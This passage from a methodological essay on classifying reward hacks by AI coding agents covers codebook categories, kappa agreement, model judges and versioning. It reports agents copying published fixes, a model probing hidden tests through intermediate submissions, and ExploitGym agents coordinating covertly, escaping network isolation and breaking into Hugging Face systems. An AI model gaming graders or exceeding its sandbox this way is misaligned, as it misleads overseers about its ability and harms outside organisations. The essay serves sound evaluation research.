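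Narrow categories are useful because people can add up their counts later, while dividing a broad count requires rereading the episodes. They also show engineers what to repair. But categories can be too narrow. Gui lists 15 patterns of commands, nearly all of them ways to search for an answer that already exists, and five of these are separate ways to read the history's internal storage that all need the same repair. Gui also sorts the patterns into three levels of severity, and the lowest level is too broad. It contains both requests to the project's website and searches of local branches, which need different repairs because network isolation stops the requests but leaves the branches readable.

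Using the two codebooks together can settle much of this disagreement. The working codebook can have narrow categories as long as each belongs to exactly one broad category in the reporting codebook. Software then counts each episode once in the broad total, even if it has three narrow labels. Gui's command patterns are still useful below the narrow categories, as search terms a coder can use to find evidence.

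### Where TRACE would put four cases from 2026

TRACE's definitions date from January 2026 and are the most detailed of the published lists, so they are a good test of how quickly a long list develops gaps. Four later cases fit the definitions to varying degrees.

| Case | Nearest definitions in TRACE | What the definitions miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find the published fix for a bug | Web Search Exploitation, for the web; Metadata Mining (using filenames, paths or timestamps), for version history | Later changes stored in the project's history |
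| The software around an agent supplies the answer | Example Code Copying (using code provided in examples) | Who put the answer there |
| A model's intermediate submissions expose hidden tests | Debugger Manipulation (watching a program run to see expected values); Compiler Error Parsing | Use of the scoring channel to extract information |
| Agents attack Hugging Face during a test | Web Search Exploitation; System Call Abuse (using operating-system commands to solve problems or bypass checks) | Break-ins to other organisations' systems |

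The list had no category for version history, though the exploit was already known. Gui cites 2025 reports of agents on SWE-bench reading later changes. A list can lack a category because its writers overlooked an exploit, as well as because models had not yet found it.

### Recovering a published fix

Retrieving existing solutions doesn't need a new category, even though the exploit recurs. In Cursor's audit, Jain counted 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro as retrieved instead of worked out, and Poolside lists scraping the web for reference solutions among the hacks it found. The four facets can already express this exploit, with stored answers as the target and copying as the means.

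Copying should be split by source, however, because the repairs differ. Cursor removed the version history before each run and restored it for scoring, which did nothing about the web. For that it needed a proxy that blocks everything except approved sources of software packages. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, divide the behaviour along similar lines, with categories for the web, local history, memory and everything else. In the codebook, the split could look like this:

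| Source of the answer | Evidence in the log | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The web | A request for the fix, or for a newer version of the project | Block the network, with exceptions for packages |
| Version history | A search aimed at changes later than the starting point | Remove the history during the run |
| Elsewhere on the machine | A search outside the project for newer code or hidden tests | Build a clean image |
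| Training memory (recorded, but not counted as a hack) | The agent acts on a fix it says it remembers | Use tasks with no published fix |

The strongest argument against splitting copying by source is that agents may switch sources. When Ludwig and colleagues turned off the network on SWE-bench Multilingual, the share of episodes with an attempted shortcut barely changed for any of the three models they tested (60.7% to 58.7%, 84.7% to 83.3%, and 90.1% to 91.0%). A table with only the counts for each source could show web copying falling and history searches rising while the models were just as inclined to look for the answer. The reporting codebook should therefore keep the total for copying as its main figure and show the count for each source underneath.

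It is harder to decide whether using code remembered from training counts as an exploit. Ludwig and colleagues say it does when an agent acts on the remembered code, but not when it only thinks about it. Gui calls recall honest work because the knowledge was in the model before the run began. The choice has a large effect on the rate. With the network off and later changes removed from the history, Ludwig and colleagues' judges still recorded successful shortcuts in 23.9% to 34.0% of episodes, and memory is the most likely source of most of them. Results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, only partly support that explanation. Without a network, two models had no successful shortcuts there, but DeepSeek's model had them in 24.0% of episodes.

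Recall is better reported on a separate line than counted as a hack, because the environment's designer cannot block it and a coder can see it only if the model mentions it. Counting it would make the hacking rate depend on how much a model writes about its own reasoning. The best reason to count it is that a high score from memory overstates a model's ability to solve new problems, and readers who would count it can add the recall figure to the hacking rate.

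It is also debatable whether looking up a fix is a hack when nobody has forbidden it. The standard instructions in the experiment by Ludwig and colleagues neither allowed nor prohibited outside solutions. When the researchers told agents to write their own fixes, attempts to look them up on SWE-bench Multilingual fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. Many of the agents may therefore have been doing what a sensible engineer would do. The episodes still meet the fixed definition of a hack, because the benchmark's designer meant to test whether the agent could write the fix, but the instructions should be published alongside the rate. The entry should exclude web searches on tasks that allow them as part of the work.

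### Answers from the surrounding software

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that some entrants had put help for the test into their harnesses. One had stored encrypted solutions in its agent's program. Another had uploaded the test files along with its agent, which the company said was an accident. In both cases the model could earn a high score without looking for a loophole.

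The benchmark's owners call it cheating when the submitter gives the agent an advantage, and reward hacking when a model exploits a loophole. They remove the whole submission for cheating but set only the individual score to zero for reward hacking. Unlike cheating, reward hacking also calls for changes to the task.

A reward-hacking codebook should not add a category for answers that a person supplied. A model that follows its instruction file has done only what its developer asked, and counting such episodes would make the hacking rate depend on who entered the benchmark. The maintainer should record who introduced the answer in a separate field outside the taxonomy. Coders seem able to make the distinction. A dataset on Harbor, a site for agent evaluations, labels the two problems separately in 1,000 Terminal-Bench 2 episodes, with 469 cases of cheating by the harness and 373 of reward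 hacking by the model. However, no episode has both labels, so the dataset does not test mixed cases.

The agent ForgeCode is a mixed case. It began each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several episodes it downloaded the solution and put it in the file. Terminal-Bench lists this among its instances of cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking, a score of zero for the affected episodes. The episode belongs under copying from the web if the model chose to download the solution, and in the separate field if the company had programmed the harness to do so. A coder who sees only the finished file cannot tell which happened and should record that there is too little evidence.

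A serious argument for including supplied answers among the hack categories is that training on these episodes rewards the model for using an answer it found in its instructions, and may teach it to look for answers there. The developer can prevent this by filtering the training data on the separate field as well as on the hack categories, which doesn't change what the hacking rate means.

### Submissions that expose hidden tests

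Some tasks let a model submit unfinished work and receive feedback before its final answer. In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in these intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. The target facet covers this but the means facet does not. The target fits because the hidden tests are, loosely speaking, stored answers. No existing means fits because METR does not mention the model editing any files, and knowing about the tests did not give the model a solution to copy, so it still had to write code that passed them.

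A similar exploit appeared in OpenAI's training. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send inputs to the hidden library and compare outputs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent used a flaw in this setup to reach the original and copied it into its submission, earning a reward that reinforced the behaviour. The two tasks differ, but in both the agent used a channel meant for checking its work to get material it was not supposed to see.

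The working codebook should add an entry under "means" for extracting information through an evaluation channel. This exploit needs a different fix from others, because the designer has to limit what the channel returns and keep submitted code away from hidden material. It also needs a different method of detection, because a coder who reads only the final submission may find nothing wrong with it. The entry should require a submission with a part that serves only to reveal hidden material. This excludes ordinary use of feedback, such as submitting a solution, reading the score and improving the code.

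There is too little evidence to add this entry to the reporting codebook. METR describes the exploit in part of one sentence, and both examples come from models trained by OpenAI. The evaluation channel could also be classified as another source of copied answers and listed in the table of sources above, but that fits only the recreated library, where the agent copied the original, and not the hidden tests. If most later cases involve copying, the maintainer should merge the entry into the copying category before it reaches a published table.

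### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for each other in a shared service for software packages, used that service to reach the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions as a main cause of the incident.

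The agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the grader. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour during a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the grader accept it. According to OpenAI, some agents had read the public paper and code for the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the later attacks gained them nothing.

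An episode can be both a reward hack and a security incident, so the codebook should have coders judge each separately. It is a reward hack if the log shows that the agent was pursuing the score on its own task by unintended means. It is a security incident if the agent entered or damaged systems without permission, whatever its purpose.

| What the agent did | Reward hack | Security incident |
|---|---|---|
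| Found the answer on a public web page | Yes | No |
| Broke into another company's system to find the answer to its own task | Yes | Yes |
| Broke in to help other agents and no longer pursued its own task | No | Yes |

All three kinds of behaviour matter here because the attack spanned many episodes. Around 1,200 agents used the message board, each with its own task, and OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Coders should therefore label each agent's episode and link all the episodes to one incident record.

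The codebook also needs a new facet, reach, to record whether the agent stayed inside its environment, entered the developer's other systems or entered someone else's. A separate facet is more complicated than adding "outside systems" to the list of targets, but it means coders don't have to choose between that and "stored answers" for an agent that broke into Hugging Face to get a solution. The break-in techniques can stay in the security record, where specialists already have ways to classify them. The agents shared discoveries, so their episodes count as one event and the new facet fails the recurrence test, but the harm to another company justifies the exception for a single severe case. Software can fill in "inside the environment" for most episodes, so coders should have little extra work.

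Security teams should not have sole responsibility for reward hacks that involve break-ins. Some people would prefer this because those teams know how to contain an intrusion and whom to notify, and because "reward hack" can make a break-in sound like a trick on a test. OpenAI's experience is the best argument against it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again.

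Those repairs did not address the agents' reason for breaking out. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reward-hacking label would have directed attention to the tasks and the grader, where the developer could remove impossible problems or give agents an acceptable way to give up. The security label is just as necessary, because repairing the tasks would not have revoked the stolen credentials or warned Hugging Face.

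The incident should not dominate the published hacking rate. If a developer normally finds 1,200 hacks a quarter, several hundred linked episodes from one week would make the rate jump even if models behaved as usual otherwise. The maintainer can report the rate with and without those episodes. If the log does not show whether an agent was still pursuing its own task, the episode should stay out of the hack total but remain in the incident record.

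## Checking that people and model judges apply the categories alike

Trying a new category on twenty episodes will expose a bad definition, but measuring how consistently coders apply it takes more episodes and a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Two coders who label nearly every episode honest will agree nearly all the time, even if they never flag the same episode as a hack.

### Calculating kappa

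Cohen's kappa compares two coders' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of episodes on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two coders read the same 200 episodes, looking first for hard-coding and then for a rare new category.

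| | Hard-coding | Rare new category |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply the label | 30 | 2 |
| Only coder A applies it | 10 | 3 |
| Only coder B applies it | 10 | 3 |
| Neither applies it | 150 | 192 |
| Agreement | 90% | 97% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 95.1% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Each coder finds hard-coding in 40 episodes, or 20%. By chance, both would apply the label to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of episodes and both would withhold it from 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Each coder applies the new category's label to 2.5% of episodes, so pₑ is 0.95125. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125), or 0.38.

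The new category has the higher percentage agreement, but the coders agreed on only two of the eight episodes that either of them put in it. An average over the whole codebook would hide this, so each new category needs its own figures. Changing a single label can also move the new category's kappa of 0.38 considerably. Kappa would be 0.53 if coder B had also applied the label to one of the three episodes that only coder A labelled, and 0.20 if B had missed one of the two shared episodes.

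The remedy is an enriched sample, which includes many likely cases and near misses. But kappa also depends on how common the category is in the sample. Suppose two coders each recognise 80% of true cases, wrongly apply the label to 1% of other episodes, and make their errors independently. Their kappa will be about 0.49 if 2% of the episodes are true cases and 0.65 if half are. A maintainer should compare kappas only between samples put together in the same way.

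### Agreement and detection on TRACE

The most detailed agreement figures for reward hacks come from TRACE. Deshpande and colleagues had three software engineers independently review its synthetic conversations, and they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.776 for whether a conversation contains a hack and 0.820 for the type of hack. However, kappa appears in the note under the table only for the yes-or-no question, so it is not entirely clear what the 0.820 measures. Cohen's kappa compares two coders, so the figures for three engineers are presumably averages over pairs.

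Agreement will probably be lower on real logs than on TRACE, because a model wrote TRACE's hacked conversations to fit the categories. Engineers also rejected about 19% of the samples, more often on subjective topics such as Runtime Manipulation, so the finished collection has fewer of the cases that coders find hard.

GPT-5.2's best detection score, 63%, is a macro F1 score by the paper's definition, though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of hacks caught. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged episodes that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags). Macro F1 averages the F1 for hacked conversations with the equivalent score for honest ones.

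Very different detectors can get the same score. On TRACE's 268 hacked and 249 honest conversations, a cautious detector that flagged 94 hacks (35%) and no honest conversations would score 0.63. A detector that flagged 214 hacks (80%) and 130 honest conversations would get the same score. When Claude Opus 4.5 read conversations one at a time, it behaved like the cautious detector, missing most hacks but flagging no honest conversations. A maintainer choosing a judge should therefore ask for precision and recall separately.

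The models were far better at naming test-suite exploits than leaks or tool abuse. Test-suite exploits are usually visible in the code's syntax. For example, a reader can recognise an assertion that always passes without knowing what the user wanted. A hack that depends on meaning may look like ordinary code. Long comments can be useful documentation or padding for a quality score, and a detector has to work out the task's purpose to tell which. The engineers did well on both kinds of hack.

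Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 conversations for each model to see where the detectors went wrong. Detectors often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about what it did. They also dismissed degenerate solutions as poor engineering, even when given more explicit instructions. A codebook can address the first two errors by stating that neither the user's acceptance nor the agent's openness excuses a hack. The scores for naming hacks may be too high, because they came from another model judge that had the correct labels and was told to grade generously.

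### Agreement in studies of agent failures

Studies of agent failures in general better show what happens when coders work with real logs. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 1,593 failures from research papers and GitHub into 65 types. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear, and they rewrote the codebook before coding the full set.

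With the revised codebook, the main human annotator and a DeepSeek model reached a kappa of 0.72 on the failures from papers and 0.81 on those from GitHub. A second person then coded a sample of each without seeing the earlier labels. That person's kappa with the original annotations was 0.72 on papers but only 0.65 on GitHub.

On the GitHub failures, the model agreed with the first annotator more than another person did. The model may have applied the definitions well, but the researchers also used a model to suggest candidate labels, which could have influenced the first annotator's choices. The 0.65 agreement between the two people is a better guide to how well the definitions work on their own, although it is based on a sample of only 150 failures.

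Someone also has to settle disagreements, and their decisions can change the counts. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labeled 536 failed runs with four categories that could overlap. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more coders, was 0.62 for the runs' main categories. A fourth annotator then read every run along with the three sets of labels and made the final decision.

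In 113 runs (21%), the final set of categories differed from the combined set that the first three annotators had proposed. The fourth annotator added 123 labels that none of them had proposed and removed 69, including 16 that all three had chosen. Most of the additions (86) were to a category for repeated or stalled progress. Pairs of annotators had agreed on that category 79% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.37.

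Those two figures imply that the first three annotators applied the category to about 21% of runs on average. In the final labels, it covers 288 runs, or 54%. The category's rate therefore depended heavily on who made the final decision, and nobody measured the fourth annotator's consistency. A team that uses a final adjudicator should have a second person adjudicate a sample of the same episodes.

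Access to evidence affects agreement too. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 patterns of failure in agents that carry out scientific research, and compares two judges that used Claude Opus 5. One read the transcript in a single call, and its kappa with human labels was 0.53 on individual patterns. The other could open the agent's files and run code, and its kappa was 0.75. The second judge also had more structured instructions, so file access may not explain the whole gain. Still, a judge that cannot see the files would have trouble applying an entry that requires a changed file as evidence.

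The human labels in that study came from three experts, who reached a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of coding and revision. They apparently worked on the same 50 runs throughout. If so, their agreement partly reflects having already settled those cases. Fei and colleagues treat patterns that require judging the agent's reasoning as less reliable than patterns with evidence in the files, but they publish only overall figures, so readers can't tell how much weaker agreement was on the judgement-based patterns.

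### When model judges agree and are wrong

Model judges often agree with one another more than people do, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. People then labelled 31 runs, most of them deliberately chosen because they were difficult. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, but their shared verdict matched the human label on only 18. A team that reviewed only the judges' disagreements would have missed the other five. The error rate is probably lower on ordinary runs.

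Similarly, in TRACE, the three best detectors agreed with one another slightly more (kappa 0.812) than repeated runs of a single model did (0.795). But none of them had a detection score above 63%, so they must often have made the same mistakes.

A panel of judges provides less information when its members make the same errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The formula gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was even stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

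*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that on less than one item in the whole test. Mixing different kinds of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models made many of the same errors. These results come mostly from other kinds of grading, so the exact numbers may not carry over to reward hacks.

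A judge may also share errors with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves, and that some judges overrated models from their own developer. A judge might also overlook a shortcut that it would have taken itself. The paper recommends measuring each judge's errors on each model against known answers.

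*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a sound way to choose a judge. Three models read the reasoning in 491 confirmed hacks and decided whether it was deceptive, using the same prompt and evidence. Each pair of models agreed on 93.3% to 97.1% of the hacks. The researchers then had a person label 150 of the hacks without seeing the models' answers, and chose Claude Opus 4.8 because it agreed with that person most often. Two human coders would be better, because one person's labels can contain errors.

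### Criteria drift

A coder's standards can change during the work while the codebook stays the same. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched developers grade the outputs of language models and found that grading led the developers to refine their criteria. They compare the developers to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. They also warn that replacing the model that produces the outputs can cause drift, and people who classify reward hacks regularly have to work with new models.

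Suppose a coder labels 200 episodes from an old model and then 200 from a new one. Partway through, after seeing several serious leaks, the coder starts to count listing a directory of solutions as a hack. If ten of the new model's episodes contain nothing worse than that, its measured hacking rate rises by five percentage points only because the coder read its episodes second. Shuffling the two models' episodes together spreads the effect over both. Repeating a few early episodes near the end shows whether the coder's standard changed.

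Some changes in standards are improvements, because the examples expose a flaw in the definition. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also observed people and models revising their criteria after seeing outputs, and asked whether they had learned what mattered or had only fitted the criteria to those outputs. A maintainer can check by testing a revised entry on episodes that weren't used to revise it. If agreement improves only on the episodes that were used, the revision probably just describes those examples better.

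### Changing the judge or its instructions

Teams replace model judges often, and a new judge can change the published rate even if it agrees with people as well as the old one did. Suppose people find hacks in 40 of 200 episodes. The old judge flags 28 of those 40 and nothing else, while the new judge flags all 40 and 15 honest episodes. Both have a kappa of 0.79 with the human labels, but the reported hacking rate rises from 14% to 27.5%. The maintainer needs to know how many hacks each judge misses and how many honest episodes it flags. These counts can also help correct published rates later.

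*Incident-Arena* compared four judges on 2,272 trials that all of them had scored. One judge, Astra, labelled many more trials suspicious than the others did, so a team that switched to it could report more hacking from the same logs. The judges agreed more on how to rank the trials by suspiciousness than on which category each trial belonged to. *Incident-Arena* does not claim that any judge was more accurate than the others.

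Sometimes the codebook can remove such a difference. On *BAITBENCH* tasks whose data contained no real signal, the two judges' kappa fell to 0.52, mainly because they had different thresholds for what counted as noise. Writing a numerical threshold into the entry would give every judge the same one.

Overall agreement can also stay the same while agreement on individual categories changes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) checked two judges against 320 human labels on how models respond to disagreement. Both had an overall kappa of 0.67, but they did well on different parts of the labelling scheme. Replacing one with the other could therefore change the counts for individual categories without changing the overall kappa.

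A judge's prompt can also set how much evidence the judge requires. *FrogNano* (2026) asks a judge to check for reward hacks in episodes that simple rules have already flagged. It tells the judge that "Most candidates are false positives" and that its job is to discard them. That wording suits a crude first filter. If the team later improved the filter so that most candidates were real hacks, the same wording could lead the judge to reject too many of them, even though no category definition had changed.

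Rewording a prompt can change a model judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In a small test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) used 25 judges and 880 items, and compared the effect of rewording with how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. Rewording reduced agreement beyond that ordinary variation on all four tasks, and on two of them the researchers considered the effect large enough to matter in practice.

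### A test to run before each release

The following procedure checks the definitions with people first and then checks the judge against the labels those people settle on:

1. Fix the codebook, the judge's exact model version, its prompt and settings, and the files it can read. If any of these changes later, repeat the parts of the test that it affects.
2. Draw 100 recent episodes at random, including some that the detector cleared. For each new or changed category, add 30 episodes that nobody used in writing the entry, about half of them likely cases and half near misses.
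3. Shuffle the episodes and have two people who did not write the entries code them separately. Hide the model's name and all earlier labels. Repeat ten episodes near the end to check for drift.
4. Calculate kappa for each category and publish the four counts behind it. Keep the random and enriched samples separate.
5. Have the coders discuss their disagreements. If the wording caused them, revise the entry and test it on new episodes. A third person settles what remains.
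6. Run the judge three times on the same episodes, without showing it any labels. For each category, count the cases it misses and the episodes it wrongly includes. If the judge is new, run the old one as well.

Hiding labels matters for models as much as for people. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges that decided whether two records described the same thing. Changing a label the judge could see moved its score by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the condition. Some of those shifts may have been justified, since the judge could have noticed that the new label was wrong. But a judge that sees last quarter's labels could still repeat the mistakes in them.

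A kappa of 0.7 on the enriched sample is a reasonable minimum for a category in the reporting codebook, though any such number is partly arbitrary. AdaMAST set its minimum at 0.75 but applied it only to three broad headings. Thirty episodes are enough to identify a clearly bad entry but too few to confirm that an entry is good. If two coders agree on 27 of the 30, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

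With two changed categories, the test covers 160 episodes. At ten minutes per episode, two coders would need about 53 hours in total, plus time for the repeated episodes and the discussion. A team that does not have that much time should cut the random sample before the enriched ones, because the unchanged categories already have figures from earlier releases.

If people cannot apply a category consistently, it should stay in the working codebook. If people agree with each other but the model judge does not match them, the definition is probably sound and the judge needs a better prompt, more evidence or a replacement. Until the judge matches them, the category can enter the reporting codebook as long as people do the coding.

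## Numbering versions and mapping old categories to new ones

When new entries have passed their tests, the maintainer releases them in a new version of the codebook. Readers of the published rates need to know whether a count means the same thing under the new version as under the old one. The version number can show this if the maintainer follows a fixed rule for changing it.

### Three kinds of change

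A codebook can use the three-part version numbers common in software, such as 1.2.0. Which part increases should depend on how a change affects the labels, regardless of how much text it alters.

| Kind of change | How to recognise it | New number after 1.2.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Coders would give every episode the same label as before | 1.2.1 | Correcting a spelling or adding a clearer example |
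| Addition | A new entry takes episodes only from "other" | 1.3.0 | An entry for talking a grading model into a higher score |
| Breaking change | Some episodes would move between named categories, or into or out of the hack total | 2.0.0 | A split, a merger or a new exclusion rule |

Even a one-line edit can be a breaking change. If a codebook counts merely listing the files in a solutions directory as leakage, and the maintainer adds a sentence to exclude it, later leakage rates will be lower than they would have been under the old text. Rewriting a whole entry in plainer language is only a wording change if coders still apply the label to the same episodes. If the maintainer can't tell whether a change is breaking, it is safer to treat it as breaking.

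Only the reporting codebook needs these numbers. The working codebook may change several times a week, and the date and time of the last edit are enough to identify a version.

### Why an added category can break a comparison

Coders look for the category that fits a hack best, so what they put in one category depends on which others are available. Suppose that under version 1.2.0, coders label 40 of 100 hacks as copying and 10 as "other". The maintainer then adds a category for extracting information through an evaluation channel and changes nothing else. When coders relabel the same 100 hacks, they put 12 in the new category, 8 of them from copying and 4 from "other". Copying falls from 40 to 32, although its definition hasn't changed.

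RH-Detect, the detector benchmark by Quan and colleagues, seems to have this problem. Its category for gaming the style of an answer originally had one subcategory, verbosity padding, and the mapping puts all the style hacks from the School of Reward Hacks dataset there. The paper's example of a style hack is a recommendation letter full of superlatives, written for a grader that counts positive words. When the researchers later added another dataset, they also added a subcategory for keyword stuffing, which describes the letter better. Unless someone relabels the older rows, a count of keyword stuffing will leave out cases like the letter.

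Before numbering a new entry as an addition, the maintainer can have coders relabel 50 episodes from the nearest categories with the new entry available. If any episodes move to the new entry, the change is breaking. If none do, up to about 6% of episodes in those categories could still move, so the release notes should include the test result. The "other" category loses episodes with every addition, so readers shouldn't compare its counts between versions.

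### How ATT&CK and CWE number their entries

MITRE, an American non-profit, has dealt with these problems for years while maintaining two security catalogues. ATT&CK lists what attackers do, sorted into tactics (their aims) and techniques (their methods). The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw in software and hardware.

MITRE gives version numbers to both the ATT&CK catalogue and its entries. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the first part of the catalogue's number goes up with each regular release and the second part goes up with small corrections. Entries have had two-part numbers since October 2018, and MITRE's *Updates* (2018) lists a change of name or scope as a major change to a technique.

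ATT&CK's version number doesn't show whether old and new labels are comparable. Versions 19 and 20 each raised the number by one, but version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026), while the biggest change in version 20 was wider coverage of recent attacks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). A reward-hacking codebook should number its entries separately, as ATT&CK does, but change the first part of its own version number only for breaking changes.

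MITRE's *Versioning Philosophy*, still marked as a work in progress, argues that one number can't describe different kinds of changes, so ATT&CK numbers its data format separately from its content. A team that labels reward hacks likewise needs separate numbers for its codebook and its record format. It also needs a third number that covers the judge's model, prompt and settings, because replacing the judge can nearly double a reported rate even when the codebook hasn't changed.

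Software that classifies the changes can label too many of them as major, as it does for CWE. MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 counts a text change as minor only if it affects nothing but capitalisation and punctuation, and counts most others as major. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports major changes to 1,179 entries, 81% of those in the earlier version. The comparison also marks changes to an entry's name, description or relationships, but a person still has to decide whether the entry now covers different flaws.

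MITRE uses "breaking" differently in CWE, for changes that may stop other people's programs from reading the files. For example, version 5.0 replaced the term "Category" with "Grouping", which affects programs but doesn't by itself change what an entry covers. MITRE's release process is still worth copying. It announced the changes almost eight weeks ahead, published draft files for testing, and released version 4.21 alongside 5.0 for people who still needed the old format. A maintainer of a reward-hacking codebook could likewise publish a draft before each breaking release and report rates under both versions for one period.

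### Retiring an entry without losing its meaning

An identifier should keep one meaning permanently, because old labels will still refer to it after the entry is retired. In ATT&CK, MITRE revokes an entry when another replaces it, naming the replacement in the release notes, and deprecates an entry that has no replacement. Deprecated entries can return. Version 20 restored a technique for attacking mobile devices that had last appeared in version 11. This is a reason to keep the definitions of dormant categories.

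Retired CWE entries keep their numbers. MITRE lists 67 of them, and their pages give the reason for retirement, a dated history and an instruction not to use the number for real flaws. The reason helps show whether old labels can be converted automatically. According to OpenCVE, a site that reproduces CWE's text, CWE-423 was a duplicate whose content all moved to CWE-441, so a program can change every CWE-423 label to CWE-441. CWE-249 had combined several weaknesses by accident, and only most of its content moved to CWE-785, so someone has to check each label that refers to it.

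ATT&CK's split of Defense Evasion shows why retired identifiers shouldn't be reused. MITRE gave the old tactic's identifier, TA0005, to Stealth, a narrower tactic. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that each alert in its security software stores a copy of the tactic that applied when the alert was created, so remapping a rule affects only later alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts, and a chart of those alerts over time would combine the two categories in a single line.

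MITRE sometimes keeps an entry's identifier when it changes the entry's scope. Its *Updates* (2022) describes renaming the technique "Indicator Removal on Host" to "Indicator Removal" and rescoping it to cover cloud systems better, while keeping the identifier T1070. Keeping the identifier lets existing links and tools continue to work. A reward-hacking codebook has far fewer users and entries, so it can issue a new identifier for every breaking change to an entry without much disruption.

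### Reward hacks have no common catalogue

MITRE decides what each ATT&CK identifier means, and it has an advisory council drawn from government, industry and universities. No organisation appears to define identifiers for reward hacks in this way. Quan and colleagues report in October 2026 that each of the eleven public datasets they combined used its own labelling scheme. Their six categories are the closest thing to a common list, but Quan and colleagues describe their benchmark as static. MITRE's catalogue for AI, ATLAS, covers adversaries' attacks on AI systems, not reward hacks.

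When no single group owns the taxonomy, two developers can each publish a "version 2" with a category called "test tampering" and mean different things by it. Each team should prefix its identifiers with its name, print the codebook version beside every rate, and keep the full text of every version online. Outsiders usually can't see the episodes behind a developer's figures, so they have to rely on the definitions to judge whether two rates are comparable.

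### What to store with each label

A codebook version is of little use if nobody recorded which version a coder was using. Each label should be a record of its own, with at least these fields:

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episode and category | Permanent identifiers for both | Episode 2041, H-02 |
| Codebook version | The version the coder had open | 1.3.0 |
| Coder | The person or model that assigned the label | Model judge |
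| Judge setup | Exact model version, prompt version, settings and files available | Setup 7 |
| Evidence | The log lines or changed files that meet the entry's requirement | Lines 310 to 324 |
| Date | When the coder assigned the label | 14 March |
| Origin | First coding, second reading, final decision or conversion from an older version | First coding |

When someone changes a label, the store should add a new record and keep the old one. Keeping both takes up almost no extra space, and it lets a later maintainer tell whether a label changed because the codebook changed or because someone corrected a mistake.

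Stephanie Jarmak gives similar advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, drawing partly on her own annotation system, whose taxonomy is in its third revision. She recommends keeping the original annotations when a definition changes, and distinguishing causes that a model proposed from those that a named reviewer has signed, so that nobody later mistakes a model's guess for a human decision. The record format needs its own version number, because an empty field may mean that an event didn't happen, that the software failed to record it, or that an older format stored it differently.

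She adds that revising a category's definition invalidates its agreement estimate. If "test tampering" had a kappa of 0.8 before it was split, that figure doesn't apply to either new category. Incomplete records also cause problems. The published export from her own project contains no annotations, so outsiders can't reproduce the category counts.

Jarmak calls the evidence for her taxonomy-building procedure limited, since it consists of one observational study and one method described by practitioners. Her evidence for structured records is anecdotal. The main reason to store these fields is that nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

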